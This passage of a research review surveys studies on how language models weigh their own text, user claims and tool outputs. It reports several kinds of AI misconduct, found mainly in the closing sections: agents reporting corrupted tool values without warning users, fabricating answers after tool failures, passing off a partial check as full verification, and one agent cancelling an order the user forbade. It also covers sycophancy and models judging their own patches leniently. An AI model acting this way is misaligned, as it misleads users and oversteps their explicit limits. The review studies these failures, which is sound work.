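where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ as the next one. Entropy is close to zero when the model is nearly sure what comes next, and higher when it considers many continuations plausible.

G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B answers to the same 20 prompts, written by Llama itself and by four other models. They placed each answer under an assistant label, under a user label, or in plain text without a template. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest under the assistant label. Llama's answers might just have been easy to predict, so the researchers then tested five models on their own and each other's text under the assistant label. Each model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's.

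This resembles the pattern in the code ratings, where authorship mattered most in the assistant role. The pattern comes from training. Llama's base version, before it learned to hold conversations, showed almost no difference between its own text and other models'. The developers of OLMo-3 released copies from several stages of its training, which show when the difference appears. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, OLMo-3 had lower entropy on its own text only in the assistant role. Training on preferences between answers then extended the effect to the other formats.

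The proposed mechanism doesn't require the model to know that it wrote the text. A model's own text contains few tokens to which it assigns low probability, and G. and Lindsey found that reading such text makes the model more confident about the next token, so its predictions have lower entropy. They didn't test whether lower entropy also leads to more generous ratings, and confidence about the next token is different from confidence that a patch works, so this is still only a candidate explanation.

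Models are much worse at identifying which text they wrote. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted answers to harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. When the planted answer contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified it as foreign in only 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never identified its own answers as foreign. When asked in the most effective way, it detected 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning.

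Detecting planted text was also only weakly correlated with resisting it (0.08 across all the models). Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without flagging the planted text, and sometimes flagged the text but followed it anyway. A model's ratings could therefore depend on authorship even if the model can't report who the author is.

Asking a model whether it wrote something is especially unreliable for code. Wang and colleagues showed models records of SWE-bench work and asked whether the assistant messages were theirs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to answer yes when the attempt had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no to nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Sorting patches by the models' answers would therefore partly sort them by quality.

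### Does a fresh session help?

If a model is lenient towards its own work only in the conversation that produced it, an obvious remedy is to review the work in a new one. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model did all the reviewing. The score is F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were correct.

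| Type of review | What the reviewer could see | F1 | p-value against the fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% | |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New session with the original request | The work and the request | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% | 0.004 |

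The fresh session clearly beat only one of the three alternatives, the second review in the same session. Its lead of 1.5 points over a single same-session review could easily be chance. The first version of the paper claimed a significant advantage over all three, based on one run out of three. The revised version drops one run of the single same-session review, because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives.

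The comparison doesn't isolate the role either. A fresh session moves the work out of the assistant's message, but it also removes the conversation around it and makes the input much shorter. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the others were in English. The scoring compared complaints with a Korean-language list of errors, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

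Later work is more discouraging about fresh reviews. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten current models review finished code without being told who wrote it. Each review ran in a fresh environment where the model could write and run tests. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart, written by the same author for the same request. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Converted to AUROC, the measure Khullar and colleagues used, these results would give even the best reviewer a score of only about 0.58.

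This is a long way from 0.99, and the choice of code probably explains much of the difference. The wrong implementations in BOBA came from agents that could test their work and had submitted it as finished, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. Khullar and colleagues' patches came from a single attempt without testing. BOBA's pairs also answer the same request, so a reviewer can't do well just by giving lower ratings to harder problems. A reviewer that can barely tell correct code from incorrect code in a fresh session has little accuracy to lose, so self-attribution bias may matter less for subtle mistakes.

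### Continuing and rating are different tasks

The blind spot appears with another author's errors, whereas leniency in rating code largely requires the model's own text. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models were doing different things. Tsui didn't ask the model to check anything, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict, so finding fault was part of the task.

Tsui's result with "Wait" fits this explanation. That one word removed most of the blind spot, and a request for a rating is a much clearer cue to look for mistakes. The assistant role may mainly stop a model from pointing out errors unprompted, while authorship makes its verdict more generous when it is asked for one.

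The two experiments also define success differently. Tsui requires the right final answer, but a model can rate a patch 3 out of 10 without knowing how to fix it. This may partly explain why Tsui's three small models corrected so few of their own natural errors, even in the user's message, while the code-rating models gave their own failing patches low scores at baseline. The code-rating models were also newer and stronger.

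Turn position is another possible explanation. In the previous-turn arrangement, the model starts a new reply before it rates the patch, which Jeon and colleagues found can help on its own. The same-turn result for other models' patches would rule this out, because there the rating comes in the same message as the patch. The paper doesn't report that result, according to its methods section.

BOBA suggests that models can also build on mistakes that don't appear in the assistant role. Its main test gives an agent 20 coding requests in a row, each in a new conversation. The agent finds its earlier code in the project's files, with no indication of who wrote it. When a request left tests failing, the agents repaired only 8% to 30% of those tests during the next request. After a single message saying that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. Models may often build on errors because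 they have no reason to look for them.

### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary three things independently: who wrote the patch, which message it is in, and whether the model has to rate it or build on it. For each coding issue, the experimenter would collect one failing patch from each of two models, choosing pairs that get equal ratings in a user message. Each model would then see both patches in both roles. If $r$ is the average rating, the part of the leniency that depends on authorship is

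$$(r_{\text{own, assistant}} - r_{\text{own, user}}) - (r_{\text{other, assistant}} - r_{\text{other, user}}).$$

Suppose that a model rates a failing patch 3 when it is in the user's message, and that moving it to the assistant's message raises the rating to 5 if the model wrote the patch and to 3.5 if another model did. The role changes in the same way in both cases, so it accounts for half a point of each increase, and the remaining 1.5 points depend on authorship.

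For the building task, the experimenter would ask for a new feature that depends on the patch and count how often the model leaves the error in place. If the difference in tasks explains the conflict, the assistant role should make the model leave the error more often regardless of who wrote the patch, but should raise ratings mainly for the model's own patches. If authorship matters in the same way in both tasks, the model should also be less likely to repair its own patch than the other model's.

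One more version would help separate authorship from style. A third model could rewrite each patch with different variable names, comments and layout, and the project's tests could confirm that it still fails in the same way. If the leniency disappeared, the judging model would have been responding to familiar wording. If it remained, the judging model would more likely be responding to the solution itself, perhaps because it would make the same choices again.

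## Claims made by the user: social pressure or evidence

Chat models often give up a correct answer when a user objects to it. This is usually called sycophancy, an excessive tendency to agree with the user. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced it to training on human preferences, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. On this view, the model gives in to social pressure from the user.

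The other view is that the model treats the user's claim as evidence. A user who objects may have information the model lacks, so the model should consider the objection, and its only mistake is giving the claim too much weight. If this is right, the same claim should be more persuasive when it comes from a more reliable source, and it shouldn't matter who will read the answer. If the model is instead responding to social pressure, the claim should be much less persuasive when somebody else makes it or when the user can't see the reply.

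### The same argument as a reply or a comparison

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) starts from an apparent inconsistency in how models choose between conflicting answers. Models give way easily when users challenge them, yet developers successfully use the same models to judge which of two answers is better.

They tested eight models on 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets, which cover common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Each model wrote out its reasoning with its answer. They then paired each model's answers with conflicting answers from the other models, so that the original answer was right in about half of the pairs and the conflicting answer was right in the rest.

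In the reply version, the model's answer stays in the assistant's message, and a new user message contains the challenger's full reasoning. In the comparison version, a single message contains the question and both answers, and the model has to say which is correct. The table shows how often each model chose the challenger's answer, and its override rate, which here is the share of correct original answers that it gave up:

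| Model | Chose challenger, reply | Chose challenger, comparison | Override rate, reply | Override rate, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
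| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Seven of the eight models chose the challenger's answer more often in the reply version, although for DeepSeek-V3 the difference could be due to chance. The three Llama models showed by far the largest effect.

Models switched answers more often in the reply format, whether their original answer was right or wrong. On average, the override rate rose from 31.1% in the comparison to 45.2% in the reply, while the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 55.7% to 66.4%. If half of the original answers had been right, these rates would give a final accuracy of 62.3% after a comparison and 60.6% after a reply. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to ask for a comparison in a new session. These results support that advice, but the gain in this example is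 only 1.7 percentage points.

The experiment shows that rearranging a conversation can change which answer a model accepts, even when the argument stays the same. It is weaker evidence of social pressure, because the user in the reply version only asks the model to assess some reasoning and doesn't claim to agree with it. The comparison prompt also tells the model to analyze both answers before choosing, while the reply prompt requests only a letter, so some of the extra switching could come from the lack of reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning step by step made some models less likely to change their answer after "Are you sure?" but hardly affected others.

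The model's own answer also moves from the assistant's message to the user's. If models were simply lenient towards their own work in the assistant role, we would expect them to defend it more in the reply version, where it is in the assistant's message, but most defended it less.

### What makes an objection persuasive?

Kim and Khashabi also varied the objection itself. The table gives averages over the eight models, with C standing for whichever answer the challenger had chosen:

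| User message | Chose challenger | Override rate | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Full reasoning, with a request to assess it | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A remark on where the two arguments first diverge | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Reasoning with half the sentences removed | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
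| Only the answer, with a request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |

Some of this looks like a response to evidence. When models were asked to assess the material, more reasoning was more persuasive. In a sample of 319 cases, another model scored the original arguments and the ones that led a model to change its answer, and the latter scored slightly higher on average. Models were also more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones under every type of objection.

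The first row is much harder to explain that way. "The answer should be C" contains no reasoning, yet models accepted it far more often than a complete argument. They also accepted it more than three times as often as the bare answer in the last row, which contains the same information. Social pressure could explain this, but models may also read the sentence as an instruction to change the answer, and follow it because the user has authority over the reply, without believing the claim. The last row's prompt instead includes an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis.

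An objection that doesn't name another answer helps to separate pressure from information, because it expresses little besides disapproval. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested such objections on questions that three small models could answer reliably, and found a strong effect on one of them. Llama-3.1-8B gave way on 38.6% of the questions, compared with 32.8% when the user stated a wrong opinion. Gemma-2-9B gave way on 0.8% and Mistral-7B on 10.7%, the lowest rates for either model in any condition.

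Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that three small open models gave an answer more often when the user's objection named it, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Part of this increase is probably mechanical, since a model can only match an unnamed answer by luck. They were auditing SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that reported more yielding when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. Some of SycEval's early objections named an answer while the matching late ones didn't. When both versions named one, the result reversed in three of five comparisons, with the late objection 14 to 33 points more effective. The other two comparisons, both with Qwen3-4B, showed no reversal.

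### Does it matter who makes the claim or who sees the answer?

The models Kim and Khashabi tested are now old. The closest extension to current models is by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. For each question, they picked a wrong option that another model found plausible, then added a sentence supporting it.

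In the main comparison, the claim always appears in a user message and only its stated source varies. The user might say "I believe the answer is B", or report that a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts gave that answer. The models followed the professor, the textbook and the experts far more often than the user's own opinion. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

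The evidence view predicts this, except that the models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person without credentials. A claim therefore seems to have more influence when it comes from the user, though not as much as when it comes from a professor.

The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please their audience. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim was about equally effective in both conditions. The models could have ignored the instructions, so the researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information in a separate points game.

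The test makes it unlikely that the models agree deliberately to win this particular user's approval. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from approval during training, which could persist when nobody is watching. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have reduced any attempt to please the user.

Experiments on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that yielding to users and learning from other sources partly depend on the same mechanism. In each model, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported yielding to users, and set them to zero. The models then yielded to users less often and performed almost as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also became less responsive to experts and textbooks, even when those sources were right. When the researchers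 selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70% to 85% overlap, so the two behaviors seem to share only part of a mechanism.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

A more direct way to isolate the user's influence is to change only the grammatical person. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with seven small open models in *When Truth Is Overridden*. Their prompts attributed the same wrong answer either to the user, writing "I believe", or to someone described as "they". All seven models agreed with the first-person version more often, by an average of 13.6%.

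The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often models agreed with them. For any given model, agreement rates for self-described beginners, intermediates and experts were within 4.4% of one another. This seems to contradict the finding that current models give a professor more weight than the user. The older, smaller models tested here may make less use of credentials, but the claims also differ, since anyone can call themselves an expert and a user has less reason to invent a professor.

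Two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, are base models with no chat training, so training for approval can't explain the first-person effect in them. Wang and colleagues also counted agreement on all questions, including those the models couldn't answer on their own. Their average agreement rate of 63.7% therefore measures how often the models adopted the user's claim, and is weaker evidence of how often that claim made them give up an answer they would otherwise have gotten right.

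Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured changes in probability instead of changes of answer. They asked models how likely an outcome was in three situations: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The outcomes included how a negotiation would end and whether people would consider an action moral. The extra effect of the user is

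$$\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{third}}}{1-p_{\text{third}}},$$

where $p_{\text{user}}$ and $p_{\text{third}}$ are the model's probabilities after hearing from the user and the third party. Using log-odds makes shifts comparable when models start from different probabilities.

For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion shifted the log-odds by 0.323, and attributing it to the user instead added another 0.075, so most of the shift didn't depend on the user. Starting from 50%, "Maria believes" would raise the probability to 58.0% and "I believe" would raise it to 59.8%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two shifts were 0.083 and 0.069, and the first wasn't statistically significant. A third party's opinion moved Llama-3.2-3B away from the claim by 0.079, but attributing the opinion to the user instead moved it 0.624 towards the claim. The balance between social pressure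 and evidence evidently varies a lot across models.

Atwell and colleagues treat the user's extra effect as sycophancy. This is reasonable for their tasks, where the user has no obvious advantage over Maria, but it wouldn't be for a question about the user's own job.

A first-person claim doesn't always lead to more agreement. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that when a user said "I believe" followed by something false, models often corrected the claim, even though the question was whether the user believed it. They more readily accepted that someone named James believed the same thing. Perhaps models treat "James believes" as a fact about James, but take "I believe" as a reason to consider whether the claim is true.

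### Why follow a user who ranks below a newspaper?

When sources conflict, models rank individuals near the bottom. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or thing, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, named people or social media accounts, and measured how much this changed the model's probability of choosing each answer. Inventing the facts and sources kept the models' existing knowledge from affecting the results.

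Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and the same number gave this ordering when "Can't be answered" was an option. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

An individual could rank below every institution and still outweigh the model's own earlier answer, which has no stated source. Schuster and colleagues found that every model preferred information from a named person to information with no source at all. This may explain why users can get their way simply by saying "The answer should be C", since that claim conflicts with the model's earlier answer rather than with a government agency. The results for current models fit this explanation, since the user had more influence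 than an uncredentialed third party but less than a professor or a textbook.

A user's objection may also be evidence in itself, because the user has presumably read the model's answer and rejected it. A stranger's name above a table doesn't indicate whether that person has seen the other table. The experiments on stated sources don't test the effect of an objection.

A user who repeats a claim over several messages might also make a model more likely to believe it, though these experiments only tested repeated tables in a single prompt. When the same social media table appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government table, although the second copy added no evidence. Repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original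 ranking.

### When is it right to believe the user?

Users are usually the best available source on their own lives. If a user says that her sister's name is Anna or that she is allergic to penicillin, the model should normally believe her, even if it had guessed otherwise. Users may also know about events after the model's training ended. If a user says that a minister resigned this morning, a model whose knowledge stops last year should accept the news provisionally, or search for it if much depends on the answer, rather than say the user is wrong.

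A model should defer much less to a user's arithmetic, because it can check the calculation itself. Claims that come with an argument fall between these cases, and the model should judge the argument.

Bayes' rule describes how much a claim should matter. Suppose a model is choosing between answers B and C, and the user says C. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{claim})}{P(B \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid C)}{P(\text{claim} \mid B)}.$$

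If the model starts out 90% sure of B, the odds of C are 1 to 9. Suppose users are three times as likely to say C when C is true as when B is true. When a user says C, the odds become 3 to 9, so the model should give C a probability of 25% and keep its answer, with less confidence. If the question is the name of the user's sister, users might be hundreds of times as likely to say C when it is true, and the model should switch immediately. Language models don't generally follow this rule, but the example shows why the same willingness to switch can be right for one question and wrong for another.

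Sycophancy benchmarks mostly use questions with fixed answers, so they leave out many of the cases where users know best. They can also count good changes as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that SycEval includes corrections of wrong answers in its overall sycophancy rate, although SycEval also reports them separately. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, when the late objection named an answer, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected rose from 13.8% to 42.4%, while the share of right answers it gave up fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. A combined rate would make the model look more sycophantic, even though it had become better at accepting corrections.

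Shapira and colleagues suggest judging a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a model can reasonably believe a misprint in a respected textbook. It makes a mistake if it abandons a well-supported calculation because a user sounds annoyed, even if the user happens to be right.

They also found that less sycophantic models tend to be more stubborn in general. They tested false claims about questions the models had answered correctly and true claims about questions the models had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user made models less willing to believe experts and textbooks as well. A benchmark that counted only concessions to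 the user would score both the stubbornness and the warnings as improvements.

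## Claims returned by a tool: over-trust and neglect

Models can trust tools too much or too little, as they can with users, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which they do. Yang and colleagues found that models often repeat a tool's errors, even on questions they can answer without it. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues found that math models often ignore correct results from their own code and give a wrong answer instead.

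### How to corrupt a tool

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models a search engine, a sub-agent (a second model that summarizes documents) and a code executor. They let each tool run normally, then changed only the part of its output that mattered for the answer.

For search, the models wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. A plausible error was a real value that had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, the results might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Less plausible errors were either answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor, or made-up values, such as an absurd number or the name Teslan Fengrave. Another model rewrote the results to remove the right answer and make the false one read naturally.

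Each of the sub-agent's plausible errors replaced a main claim in a summary with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer described a network that used convolution instead of attention. A second version kept all the true claims and added a false one, which isn't clearly less plausible than the replacement.

The code executor solved 300 arithmetic problems. If its correct output was $o$, the model saw

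$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100},$$

where $s$ and $d$ are each either 1 or −1. For plausible errors, $p$ was between 1 and 100, and for implausible ones between 101 and 10,000. If the right answer is 200 and $p$ is 25, the model sees 250, 160, −250 or −160. The draws favored small values, so about half of the plausible errors had a $p$ below 10.

### How often models repeated the errors

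The table gives averages over the 14 models. The last column covers unrelated answers for search, added claims for the sub-agent and large errors for the code executor.

| Tool | Right without the tool | Plausible errors adopted | Override rate, plausible errors | Second kind of error adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% |
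| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

The code executor gives the clearest evidence of over-trust, because the models rarely needed it. The four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, but adopted the executor's error on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. How often a model accepts errors can also vary widely between tools. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor and 67.7% of those from search.

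A smaller test gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the plausible errors, and their override rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%), and each model answered only once without the tool, so a lucky guess could count as knowledge.

Some of the overrides in the search figure are arguably reasonable, since facts change and none of the corrupted results gave the right answer. But a model has much less reason to give up an answer that can't change, and the override rate was nearly the same for facts that never change (53.9%) as for facts that change quickly (56.1%). All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a corrupted search.

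The study's highest rates came when a sub-agent reported on a long document and the model answered a multiple-choice question about it. Models adopted 94.7% of the report's errors, and the override rate was 91.9%. These rates are less informative than they look, because many of the answers the models gave up were probably guesses. Without the report, models got only 40.3% of these four-option questions right, and random guessing would get 25%.

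### Noticing an error and reporting it anyway

Two Qwen models in the test reason before answering and expose that reasoning in full. In the code executor runs where they adopted a plausible error, they mentioned some conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, and wrote down the correct value 73.0% and 64.2% of the time. The mentions of conflict include remarks about rounding and formatting, so the correct values are better evidence that the models had the correct answer available. The rates for OpenAI's models were far lower, but OpenAI exposes only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

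*MemToC* (2026) is a benchmark of conflicts between tools and memory. In two of four model families, a probe found the model's own correct answer near the top of its internal representation even as the model followed the tool's wrong answer.

Across search and code, Yang and colleagues found that only 4.2% of the answers that contained an error included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from Muse, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

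Nearly every model also called the code executor more often when its output was wrong, which suggests they were checking the result. But the experiment applied the same factor every time, so rerunning the calculation produced the same wrong number and seemed to confirm it.

A model that works out the right product and then reports the executor's number doesn't seem to have been deceived by the tool. The models had instructions to use the executor, and some may have taken that as an instruction to report whatever it returned. If so, part of the adoption rate measures obedience to the prompt, although the user still gets a wrong number without a warning.

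### Correct results that models ignore

Xu and colleagues studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning to write and run Python while solving math problems. In one example, a model has to find the smallest squared distance from the origin to the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. Its code returns the correct value, 17, but the model answers 18, the result of its own reasoning.

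They call this "Tool Ignored" and measure it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong final answers where the code's output was correct}}{\text{all wrong final answers}}.$$

A language model with access to the reference solution judged whether the code's output was correct. The share was at least 15% for every combination of four models and four datasets. In a separate audit of more than 32,000 cases, 40% to 60% of the wrong answers involved a contradiction between the model's reasoning and its code, and in over half of those the model kept its own conclusion.

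The share is calculated only over wrong answers, so it can't be compared with an adoption rate. For a model that gets 85% of problems right, a share of 15% would mean ignoring a correct result on about 2% of all problems. Counting only wrong answers also exaggerates how often models ignore correct results, because when the code is right and the model uses its result, the final answer is normally right and isn't counted. One would therefore expect to find models rejecting tool results among the wrong answers, even if they usually accept them.

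The paper shows that neglect causes errors, but it doesn't show that these models generally prefer their own reasoning. *MemToC* gives a better comparison of over-trust and neglect because it measures both in the same model. At least on this benchmark, over-trust is a much larger problem. Llama-3.3-70B followed correct tools 96% of the time, but kept only 21% of its correct answers when a tool contradicted them. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters kept between 6.5% and 17.1%.

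### When models trust the tool

The models had much more reason to trust their code in the arithmetic study than in the competition math study. Evaluating a single arithmetic expression takes one line of Python that is hard to get wrong, so it normally makes sense to believe the output. Code for a competition problem has to set the problem up correctly, and the model may have misread the question or left a bug in the program. The math models had also been reasoning in writing, so they often had a conclusion of their own to weigh against the result. The prompts also differed, because two of the math models were told that they could choose whether to believe the result.

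Models also seem to accept a tool's errors more often when they know less about the subject. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted 24.0% of the sub-agent's plausible errors about papers published before their training ended, and 55.4% of those about newer papers. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) summarizes two older studies that fit this pattern. In one, models used outside evidence when their initial confidence was weak, but kept their own belief when the evidence was too far-fetched. In the other, ChatGPT often stuck to a wrong memory despite correct evidence. Guo et al. suggest this could explain why some chatbots reject today's date or dramatic recent news even when a tool has just confirmed it.

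Models that can see the evidence themselves may be harder to mislead. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. When an agent's answer was right before a tool call and the tool's output was wrong, the agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The figure is rough because two automated rounds of labeling disagreed on at least one label for 35% of the cases.

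The size of an error matters less than whether it is obviously impossible. In the code executor test, raising the error factor from at most 2 to as much as 101 lowered adoption only from 35.5% to 24.5%. Reversing the sign had a much larger effect. Among the plausible errors, models adopted 56.3% of those that kept the sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

GPT-OSS-120B shows this especially clearly. It adopted every plausible error on logarithms and exactly half of those on powers. About half of the errors in each group had the wrong sign. A negative result was impossible for the powers, which were all of positive numbers, but a logarithm can be negative. The model seems to have rejected results that were obviously impossible and accepted nearly everything else, although it could solve most of the problems itself.

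The search errors follow the same pattern. Models adopted invented values less often than real but incorrect ones, but they still did so 36.9% of the time, about three times as often as they adopted unrelated answers. A model can reject "11" as a chancellor without knowing who the chancellor is, but it can't rule out an invented name like Teslan Fengrave in the same way, because that person might have taken office last month.

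### Why tool results may escape scrutiny

Models usually call a tool for something they lack, such as a recent fact or the result of a long calculation, and they might keep trusting tools out of habit even when they know better. This can't fully explain the code results, because those models could usually have worked out the answer themselves. They may just have skipped the work once a tool had supplied a number.

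The other explanation is that tools may be right so often during training that checking them uses extra tokens for little gain. This is plausible, as it was for fake verdicts in tool results, but no one seems to have tested it directly. A test would train copies of one model in environments that differ only in how often the tools return false values, then compare how often each copy overrides its tools.

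*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training and found that agents tolerated occasional failures well. But the failed tools returned a message that they were unavailable, so the agents never had to decide whether to believe a false result.

Yang and colleagues trained three models on a mix of correct and corrupted search results to see whether training could reduce over-trust. The table gives two changes from the untrained model, in percentage points: accuracy when the search results were correct, and adoption of plausible errors. A good method would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

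| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples with correct results | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| The same, plus examples of resisting errors | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference training, resisting over adopting | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, half of results corrupted | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

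The first row partly tests the training explanation, which predicts that practice with reliable tools should make a model more trusting. Of the three models, only GPT-OSS-20B became more trusting. Adding examples of resistance hardly helped it, so something else about the fine-tuning may have caused the change. Qwen3-30B wrote all the examples, so GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma were trained on another model's text.

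The last row doesn't refute the explanation, because training on 452 questions is tiny compared with the models' earlier training. A habit learned from millions of tool calls could easily persist.

Preference training was the only remedy that lowered adoption in all three models, and in two of them the reduction was small enough that it could be due to chance. A fifth method, which trained Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model's predictions, slightly raised adoption and reduced accuracy when the tool's results were correct from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

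*MemToC* had more success with preference training, but the gain depended on the form of the false claim. The share of correct answers that a Gemma model kept rose from 66.9% to 78.1% when the claim was a bare value, but only from 31.4% to 36.1% when it was in a passage of text. Even before training, the model kept its correct answers about twice as often when the claim was a bare value.

### A verdict that covers more than the tool checked

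A model can also go wrong when a tool's output is true, by reading too much into it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to reconcile a user's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom logs. The location data puts the user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which nobody could manage on foot. A careful agent would report the problem instead of presenting the findings as verified.

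The agent has a tool called `verify_wellness_evidence`, which checks only whether the times in the logs line up. Gemini 3 Flash called it, got a positive result, and correctly reported that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". But it also treated this result as verifying the whole record, including the locations, which the tool doesn't check. The tool's name makes this mistake easy because it suggests that the tool verifies all the evidence.

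None of the ten models listed for this case raised the problem. Some explained the gap away, for instance by suggesting that the user was "likely in transit". Liu and colleagues count this as a failure too. That seems a little harsh, because 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car. But the models were guessing and didn't tell the user.

Annotators chose this one case as instructive, so it shows how the error happens but not how often. Among the benchmark tasks where the reason to stop appeared only partway through, 74% of failures came from agents that went ahead after a tool had already returned the warning sign.

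A tool's status report can have the same effect as a verdict. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had agents call tools that always returned unusable results, such as empty, outdated or cut-off values. The agents never answered dishonestly when the tool marked the result as an error, but the rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3% when it marked the same sort of result "ok". The agents evidently relied on the status and paid too little attention to the content.

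Even a clear error message doesn't always change what an agent does. In another *AGENTABSTAIN* task, the user forbade a cancellation unless a verification tool approved it, but the tool was broken. GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, got an error each time, and cancelled anyway.

### Prompts, labels and steering

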